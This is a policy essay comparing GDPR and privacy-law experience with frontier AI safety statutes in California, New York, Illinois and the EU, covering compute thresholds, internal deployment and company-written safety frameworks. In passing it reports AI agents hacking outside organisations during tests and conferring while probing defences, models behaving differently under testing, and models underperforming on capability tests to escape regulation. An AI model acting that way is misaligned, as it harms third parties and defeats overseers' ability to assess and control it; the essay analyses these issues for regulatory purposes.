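Regulation worked better in the shorter examples that Bommasani and colleagues give, such as pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws, but belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are easier than AI. A government can regulate the cars and buildings within its borders. A driver who buckles up is also safer whatever other people do, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

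In the internet, tobacco and oil cases, the early warnings proved right. Dickinson's examples were fears that led to bad laws. Neither set is a random sample of new technologies, so we can't use them to estimate how often early legislation helps.

### What the GDPR did, as far as economists can tell

The GDPR is a better source of numbers on a law's effects. Most researchers have used difference-in-differences, in which they measure how much something changed in Europe after the law, then subtract how much it changed over the same period in a group the law didn't affect. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

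Johnson describes three obstacles to estimating the GDPR's effects. Researchers rarely have a clean comparison group, because the law also binds foreign firms that serve Europeans, and many multinationals applied it worldwide. Compliance was patchy, so an estimate may show only the effect of partial compliance. The GDPR also reduced the data available to researchers.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. According to Johnson's review, it found that the number of EU deals fell by 26 percent after enforcement began. The effect was strongest for new, data-related and consumer-facing firms, as one would expect if the GDPR was the cause.

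The size of the effect is less certain because investors can move money between countries. Suppose European deals fell from 100 to 90 while American deals rose from 100 to 105. The method would give a loss of 15. But if the five extra American deals came from investors who had left Europe, the real European loss would be 10. A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU and moved towards ventures closer to home, although they partly offset this by joining deals led by European investors.

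The most dramatic estimates of the GDPR's effects come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Its economic model implied that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

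Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google had begun removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the GDPR should also have affected, saw no similar drop.

This is a strong objection to the figure for exits. It is less convincing for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, and a purge of junk apps would not obviously cause that drop. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably did cause some apps to be withdrawn, but the estimate of a third is much too confident.

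**Data use.** In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. They found that EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than comparable American firms. They calculated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22 percent rise in the cost of data, but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Reducing data use was one of the law's aims, so this is among the few studies to measure an intended effect.

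Results for tracking were more disappointing. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used, but Johnson reports that the number returned to its old level within months. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of mobile apps, found that developers kept sharing data with multiple third parties.

**Websites and competition.** Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 online firms and found that recorded page views and revenue from EU users fell by 12 percent. Part of that drop came from visits that still happened but could no longer be recorded because users had refused consent. An earlier version of the study, which Johnson reviews, could establish only that the real fall was at least about 0.5 percent. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and found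 that weekly visits were down 4.88 percent after three months and 10.02 percent after eighteen, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. Two studies in Johnson's review also found that the market for website technology became more concentrated just after the GDPR deadline, apparently because sites that had to drop some vendors kept the bigger ones.

Researchers have had much less success measuring whether people gained privacy. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that existing work mostly measures economic and competitive effects rather than whether the law met its own objectives. Annual surveys of Norwegian students showed no increase in their sense of control over their data. Polish students valued four of the GDPR's rights at about €6.50 a month, but survey answers about hypothetical prices are weak evidence.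 So the costs look larger than the benefits partly because economists can count venture deals more easily than they can measure privacy.

### The parts that AI law has borrowed

Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes state laws built from safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. All three have older equivalents.

| Borrowed part | In privacy and security law | In frontier AI law |
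|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | The GDPR gives firms 72 hours to report a data breach | New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident; California also requires reports |
| Written risk programme | American financial firms must keep a written security programme | California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks |
| Outside assessment | FTC settlements often make a company hire an outside security assessor | Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028 |
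| Fines tied to turnover | GDPR fines reach 4% of global annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Act fines for general-purpose models reach 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| A state law that becomes a national norm | California's breach notification law of 2002, which every other state followed | California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois followed with similar laws |

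New York borrows especially directly from cybersecurity regulation. Hancock notes that the RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Unlike Europe, New York sets the same maximum fines for companies of any size, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

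Lee Tiedrich, a former AI adviser at the Commerce Department, told Broadband Breakfast's panel that other countries had not followed the EU on AI as much as they had on privacy. One likely reason is that the GDPR lets personal data flow freely to countries with adequate protection, which gives foreign governments an incentive to copy it. The AI Act offers no comparable incentive.

### Where the comparison fails

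Data breaches are so common that if a law halved them from, say, 1,000 a year to 500, researchers would have a good chance of noticing within a year or two. The disasters that frontier AI laws address may be too rare to measure this way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe would be 67 percent without the law and 82 percent with it, so a clean record over that period would be only weak evidence that the law worked.

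Legislators could also wait to learn from privacy scandals, because each one did limited damage. Most victims of a data breach can replace a bank card or change a password, though leaked medical records can't be made private again. If the first serious AI failure kills thousands of people, legislators will learn from it too late. They can learn earlier from near misses such as the July incident, but only if they hear about them and can judge how close each one came to disaster.

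The GDPR also covers far more firms than frontier AI laws do. It has no minimum firm size, and Jiménez Hernández, one of Demirer's co-authors, put the number of firms affected at over 20 million. Frontier laws cover a handful of developers and often impose the heaviest duties only on the richest. Evidence that the GDPR hurt small apps and new ventures is therefore a poor guide to how the Illinois act will affect a company with $500 million in revenue. But it is a good reason to be careful about lowering that revenue threshold.

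Supervising only a few companies should be easier in some ways. Privacy regulators had to write rules for the whole economy and then pick a few targets for enforcement, while an AI regulator could know every developer. But researchers would have hardly any similar, unregulated companies to compare with the regulated ones. Independent auditors may also be harder to sustain. Johnson reports that five years after the GDPR's deadline there were 368 privacy technology vendors, almost eight times as many as in 2017, and they had millions of potential customers. An auditor of frontier models has perhaps a dozen, so upsetting one would put a large share of its potential business at risk.

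A model can also do harm before anyone buys it. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and pre-market testing, so it could fail to cover an incident like July's. This gap comes more from product law than from privacy law. The GDPR applies as soon as a firm collects or stores personal data, whether or not it sells anything, and the Illinois act comes closer to that approach by covering internal use.

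A model can act by itself, and this is the hardest difference to accommodate. Security law usually assumes that an outsider or a dishonest employee wants to steal or damage something valuable that a company has. A frontier model can be both the asset a company is protecting and the attacker. The Morris worm is a partial precedent because it spread in ways its author had not intended, but it followed fixed instructions. OpenAI's agents looked for new ways through other people's defences and, according to Broadband Breakfast, conferred with one another as they did so.

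This also makes inspection less reliable. Unlike databases, some models behave differently in tests. An outside assessment that gives reasonable assurance about a company's passwords and backups may give much less about its model. The parts borrowed from cybersecurity and privacy law therefore work best on what people at the company do, such as protecting the model's weights, writing down risks and reporting accidents.

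### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the American precedent is mainly a warning. Programmers take on "technical debt" when they ship hurried code that makes every later feature harder to add. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments build up a similar "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries to cover a new technology, and that the United States has been doing this with computers for decades and is now doing it with AI.

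Some critics worry that a safety law for a few frontier developers wouldn't address surveillance or concentration in the markets those developers rely on. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud services, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never dealt with either problem in those markets. The same lack of underlying law makes the critics doubt Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA can function because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a federal agency, and AI has no such law or agency.

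They want Congress to create an expert agency that would cover safety testing, competition and data protection together. They had favoured something like this for a while. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) had already catalogued the literature on a new digital regulator in March, before the summer's incidents. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) goes further and describes the loss of public capacity as the result of a deliberate project over decades. Its example is Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken it.

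A defender of partial laws could reply that they taught people how to regulate. The 1973 code became a foundation of data protection law around the world, even though Congress had applied it only to federal agencies. Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, later helped write California's privacy laws, so experience from an agency with limited powers informed stronger legislation. Europe's record also supports this reply. According to Johnson, some European privacy laws were enforced so lightly before the GDPR that companies could ignore them. The EU later replaced its 1995 directive with the GDPR, which companies took seriously.

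I would not expect that sequence to happen automatically, though, and Soltani's own testimony shows why.

Soltani told the Senate that the FTC needed wider authority and described how hard it was to bring cases against technology companies. Expertise is of limited use to an agency that lacks the power to act on it. Congress has not applied the principles of the 1973 code to companies in general, more than fifty years after it was written.

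The comparison with software is also imperfect, because hurried code causes trouble when new code has to run on top of it, while a frontier safety law does not obviously make a privacy law harder to pass. Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that any one approach may be better than nothing. The danger is greater when a weak federal law displaces stronger state ones. Bommasani and colleagues found that this happened with tobacco, where weaker federal rules overrode states' attempts to respond forcefully to the harm.

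## Deciding whom and what the law covers, and keeping the definition current

Unlike the GDPR, a frontier safety law applies to only a few companies, and legislators have to define them in terms that will still work for the next generation of models. They can base the definition on the amount of computation used to train a model, the capabilities it shows in tests, the company's size or spending, or what people use the system for.

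The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems mainly by their use, so a system that screened job applicants would have faced strict duties and a spam filter would not. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that this left a gap for general-purpose models, which can underlie thousands of applications at once. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned the Commission about the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. By December 2023 negotiators had added separate duties for the models themselves. Uuk reasonably takes this as evidence that lawmakers can adapt, but they were changing a bill, which is easier than changing a law.

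Computation is a more practical basis for a safety law than tested capability, though tested capability comes closest to measuring danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. A company knows in advance roughly how much computation it plans to buy. Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming mainly from larger training runs, and wrote that relying on computation would make much less sense if better algorithms changed that.

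### The tests in the statutes

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and applies the stricter safety duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

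The law firm WilmerHale (2025) notes that a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also use other grounds, such as a model's number of parameters, benchmark results or reach in the European market, to decide that it has high-impact capabilities. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

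California set its threshold ten times higher. The statute, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. It must then publish a short report with each new model it releases, notify the state of serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Further duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

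New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would burden large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced these tests with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois used the same two thresholds as California, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' definitions "materially identical".

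### Estimating a model's training computation

Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. They multiply by six because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

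Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4 percent short of California's. If the developer doubles the training text to 80 trillion tokens, the total becomes 1.92 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds.

The three state laws also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer of the first model spent another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26, making it a frontier model. A developer near the threshold could also stay below it by ending training slightly early. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because leading developers rarely publish their parameter and token counts.

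### How a fixed threshold ages

When the Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many more models would follow. They assumed that total computation for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year and that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

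| Training computation | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Maldonado cites a separate projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give about 56 in 2028, below Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Kumar and Manning built their forecast on Epoch's data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. They also warn that their totals are not counts of regulated models. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, for example, while companies that modify existing models could add to the number.

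Maldonado thinks a rule for a handful of systems will eventually impose a "compliance tax" on hundreds. That worry is more serious in the EU than in the American states. Eighty-one models could come from a dozen companies, and a small developer with a model above 10^26 operations has only the lighter state duties. The EU has no revenue test, so its stricter duties could reach small firms unless they rebut the presumption. The United States should soon have an official count of companies, because New York's law requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers.

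A fixed threshold can also miss models it ought to cover. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in four years, or 1.25 × 10^25. A model trained with that many operations would fall below the state thresholds but stay just above the European one.

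Maldonado lists distillation among the shortcuts that produce a capable model without a huge training run, along with pruning (removing parts of a model) and quantization (storing its numbers less precisely). The state laws probably cover pruned and quantized models, because they count the original training run when a developer modifies its own model. It is less clear whether they cover a distilled model, which has new parameters and its own, much smaller training run. A developer could argue that the larger model's computation doesn't count. New York's original act addressed distillation directly, but the amendments removed that part.

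The state laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but none of the computation done when the model is used. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model reasons for 100,000 tokens before it answers, the answer takes about 8 × 10^16 operations. A billion such answers would take nearly as much computation as training the model did.

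### Hanson's argument that coverage must keep widening

The economist Robin Hanson objects more generally, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that an AI regulator might eventually cover most software and hardware. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, so more and more companies and countries can afford any given level of capability. If a level is dangerous enough to regulate today, a consistent regulator would have to keep regulating it as it spreads to ever smaller developers, and from specialised data centres to ordinary computers. Hanson also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and he notes that agencies tend to expand even when technology doesn't change.

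How fast this happens depends on which cost matters. Hanson's tenfold annual fall is in the cost of answering questions, while frontier laws bind the companies that train models. At his rate, a capability that costs $100 million would cost $100,000 in three years. If the cost halved every 16 months, in line with the Reason Foundation's figure, the same fall would take about 13 years. Cheaper chips and distillation would shorten that, so Hanson may be right about the direction, but legislators probably have more time than they would at his rate.

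One option is to regulate only the most capable systems of the day and release older ones from the rules as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning found that this kind of threshold would keep the number of new models covered manageable. They project that a law covering every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35.

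Hanson accepts that this makes sense if more powerful systems can restrain less powerful ones, but he argues that if the rules held back the leaders, everyone else would catch up and the number of covered developers would grow anyway. That would be a problem for a cap on capability. It matters much less for the present state laws, which require plans and reports and leave developers free to build more capable models.

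A more basic weakness of a moving threshold is that some dangers don't shrink when better models appear. It may be safe to stop regulating an old hacking model, because defenders with newer models may be able to repair the flaws it can exploit. But if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026, it can probably still do so in 2030, and by then many more people may be able to build a similar model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

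### Who can change the definition

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also consider federal and international definitions.

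The department can only recommend changes, though. Earlier drafts would have let California's attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. New York's new AI office must include any recommended changes to the state's law in yearly reports from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency is to do the same from 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement New York's law, but it probably can't use them to replace a number that the legislature wrote into it.

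The European Commission has more freedom because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block. Maldonado notes that the article specifically mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer may be able to get an older model out of the stricter duties by showing that its capabilities no longer match theirs.

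The Commission's power is better for keeping pace with new models, but the American procedure gives elected legislators more control over who has to comply. A compromise would let an agency adjust the number within statutory limits.

### Covering companies by their spending

A different remedy is entity-based regulation, which covers a developer based on what kind of company it is and applies to all its relevant models. For example, the Reason Foundation describes Michigan's House Bill 4668 as having no compute threshold and covering any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

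The California, New York and Illinois laws already go partway, because a developer must pass both a model test and a revenue test before the fuller duties apply. But revenue and spending can give very different results. Consider three invented companies, each with one model on sale in the EU:

| Company | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations; spends $300 million a year; revenue of $2 billion | Stricter duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | No duties | Covered |
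| B: trained with 1.92 × 10^26 operations; spends $600 million a year; no revenue last year | Stricter duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| C: distilled with 5 × 10^24 operations for $4 million; revenue of $50 million | Basic duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise | Probably no duties | Not covered |

Company B is the most troubling case for the states. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train one of the world's most capable models and have no duty to publish a safety framework until it earned enough revenue. A spending test would fix this and discourage companies from splitting their work among several models that each stay below a compute threshold.

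But spending is a crude measure of danger. A rich company could fall under the Michigan bill for building something harmless, and company C would escape it even if its distilled model were as dangerous as the original. Somebody would also have to audit the accounts and decide which costs belong to which model. A spending test may work better as a replacement for the revenue test, used alongside the compute threshold.

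California may revisit some of this soon. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, lists which companies to cover as one of the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

### Defining the frontier by what models can do

Maldonado proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to update the definition regularly. Such a definition would cover a distilled model that could help with a biological weapon and exclude an enormous but harmless one.

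If the law defines the models it covers by their capabilities, somebody has to test a model before the law can apply to it. A company could not know at the start of training whether it would have to comply, and making that possible is one of California's goals for its definition. Models that underperform in tests, deliberately or otherwise, could also escape regulation. Developers can't check their own status under Executive Order 14409, because its capability tests are classified. Publishing a test would let them check, but they could then train their models to score just below the cutoff.

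These objections suggest using a compute threshold to select models for testing, then judging those models by capability. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, since it applies automatically but can be overturned by better evidence. This approach still needs a way to find small models that turn out to be dangerous, because the Commission can't designate a model it doesn't know about.

### Testing and internal use

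Legislators also have to decide whether the law covers a model before its release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model available only inside the company that developed it. It considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of such a model.

In California, New York and Illinois, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. But a large developer's safety framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New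 York's office has to agree to it.

These summaries are confidential, and each state sees only what the company chose to assess. The Reason Foundation worries that they will become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Only large developers have to send them, which is a more serious gap. Company B could spend a year using its model to build a more capable one without telling any state about the risks, unless it had an incident serious enough to report.

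The AI Act is less clear about internal use, because its duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, although testing in real-world conditions is still covered. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. SAIG, a compliance website, cites a recital that in principle excludes models used only for internal processes, provided they don't affect third parties or people's rights.

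The first dispute over these exclusions began in October 2026. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers say the research exemption puts testing outside the law.

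The Commission can reasonably reply that the duties on general-purpose models apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which in its view begins with the large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes. A developer that intends to sell a model would then have duties long before the sale. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the law would cover internal deployment, and tests them against the exclusions. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, which might cover a model that European staff use at work.

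These arguments are all weaker for a model that a company uses only for research and never plans to sell. That case may matter most here. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies can't assume such models are out of scope. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached other people's computers, or that a model that harms third parties is no longer purely internal. OpenAI could answer that nobody had planned a real-world test, and that the Act excludes testing before release whatever the outcome.

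A court might accept either argument. The American states avoided most of this problem by defining catastrophic risk to include a model's development, storage and use, and the EU could settle the question for future cases by adding similar words to the Act.

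## Setting the duties: company-written plans or government standards

Legislators have to decide how specific a developer's duties should be. California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to write its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. They could instead have prescribed particular safeguards, or set a level of safety that every model must reach and let companies work out how to reach it.

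Under what scholars call management-based regulation, the law requires companies to write their own plans for controlling risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, uses food safety as an example. An American seafood processor must identify where contamination could enter its production line, set a limit at each of those points (such as a minimum cooking temperature), check that it stays within the limits and keep records for inspectors. A cannery and a smokehouse will have different plans, and officials do not need to know in advance what either should contain.

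Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where firms differ greatly and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. AI has the measurement problem. Nobody can tell whether a model has a one in 1,000 or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, so a legislature could not enforce a limit on that risk. Prescribing tests is risky too, since a law written in 2023 might still require the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models have outgrown. But frontier developers differ less than food processors do. A handful of companies train similar models by similar methods, so a government that knew which safeguards worked could probably write one rule for all of them.

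Some evidence suggests that planning alone can help. In her 2007 paper *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution, mostly without requiring them to carry out the plans. Toxic releases at those factories fell by roughly 30 percent compared with factories elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years. The factories also had to report their releases in pounds, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working, but AI has no equivalent measure.

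### What a large developer must do under SB 53

SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA. A large developer must describe how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of internal use. The remaining, more administrative subjects are internal governance, how the company incorporates national and international standards, and when it updates the framework.

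The statute requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject. Latham & Watkins points out, for example, that the item on outside evaluators is a self-described commitment, not a duty to hire an auditor. A company might satisfy that item by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

The company is legally required to follow its framework. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. It must also review the framework at least once a year. No official has to approve the original or the changes.

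Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all of this in the model card (a document describing a model and its tests) that it would probably have published anyway.

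The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where staff need a specific reason to read them. The law lets the office share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The office's annual public report covers only incidents. Legislators may therefore have trouble getting the summaries. New York's law expressly lets its AI office share such summaries with other government bodies.

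SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it has to explain its redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's wording is a little stronger. According to the New York State Senate, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects. This gives New York a better argument against a vague framework, although no court has interpreted the phrase. New York's office can also write rules requiring companies to report or publish more, including sending the office their frameworks. The text from the Illinois General Assembly keeps California's word "approaches". It requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so outsiders can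 check them more easily, and adds an annual compliance audit.

California and New York considered going further. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began training. New York's original act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the 2026 amendments left the act's core transparency duties largely intact, but the amended text does not contain that prohibition. Under all three state laws, a developer may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows the release.

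### The European Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also management-based but much more specific about what a company's plan must contain. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the Code that summer, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk.

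| Step | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | Send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office | Publish the framework, with redactions |
| Identify risks | Consider weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for others | Cover risks that meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk |
| Analyse them | Test the model, model how harm could happen, and estimate its likelihood and severity | Describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities |
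| Decide whether to go ahead | Define measurable risk levels, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards |
| Apply safeguards | Use safeguards that hold up against attempts to get around them | Describe the safeguards |
| Secure the model | State which kinds of attacker the security should withstand, and meet that goal | Describe the security of unreleased weights |
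| Report on each model | Give the AI Office a detailed report, normally by release | Publish a report by release |
| Assign responsibility | Say who owns, oversees and checks the management of each risk | Describe internal governance |

The Code goes furthest beyond SB 53 in its rules on whether a company can go ahead with a model. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must respond, for example by restricting the model, adding safeguards and testing again, or withdrawing it. The company still sets the levels and decides what risk to accept, so the Code is not fully a government standard. But the AI Office can read the company's reasoning and challenge it.

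Outside researchers would also generally learn more from the Californian system than from the European one, while officials would learn less. In California everyone can read the framework, but the state has no routine right to see the redacted parts. In Europe the regulator gets the full documents, and the public gets summaries if publishing them would help to assess or reduce the risk.

### What courts made of "reasonable security"

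Cybersecurity regulators have used company-written plans for more than twenty years. The 2003 American rule for financial firms required a written security programme suited to the firm's size and activities, but gave little detail about technology. In 2021, when the right precautions were fairly well known, the FTC added more specific requirements, such as encrypting customer data and using a second form of identification besides a password. Most of them took effect in 2023. This history supports California's choice to set the general duty first and the details later, but a twenty-year gap would be far too long for AI.

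The FTC had no security rule for most other companies, so it argued that failing to take reasonable precautions was an unfair business practice. The hotel group Wyndham challenged this argument after hackers entered its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told it which precautions the law required.

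In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the FTC. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute, which weighs a practice's likely harm to consumers against its benefits. The court thought that a company with such basic failings, which hackers had already broken into, could hardly be surprised that its conduct might break the law.

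LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had more success challenging the FTC. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. A security company downloaded the file in 2008. The FTC later ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order because it required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

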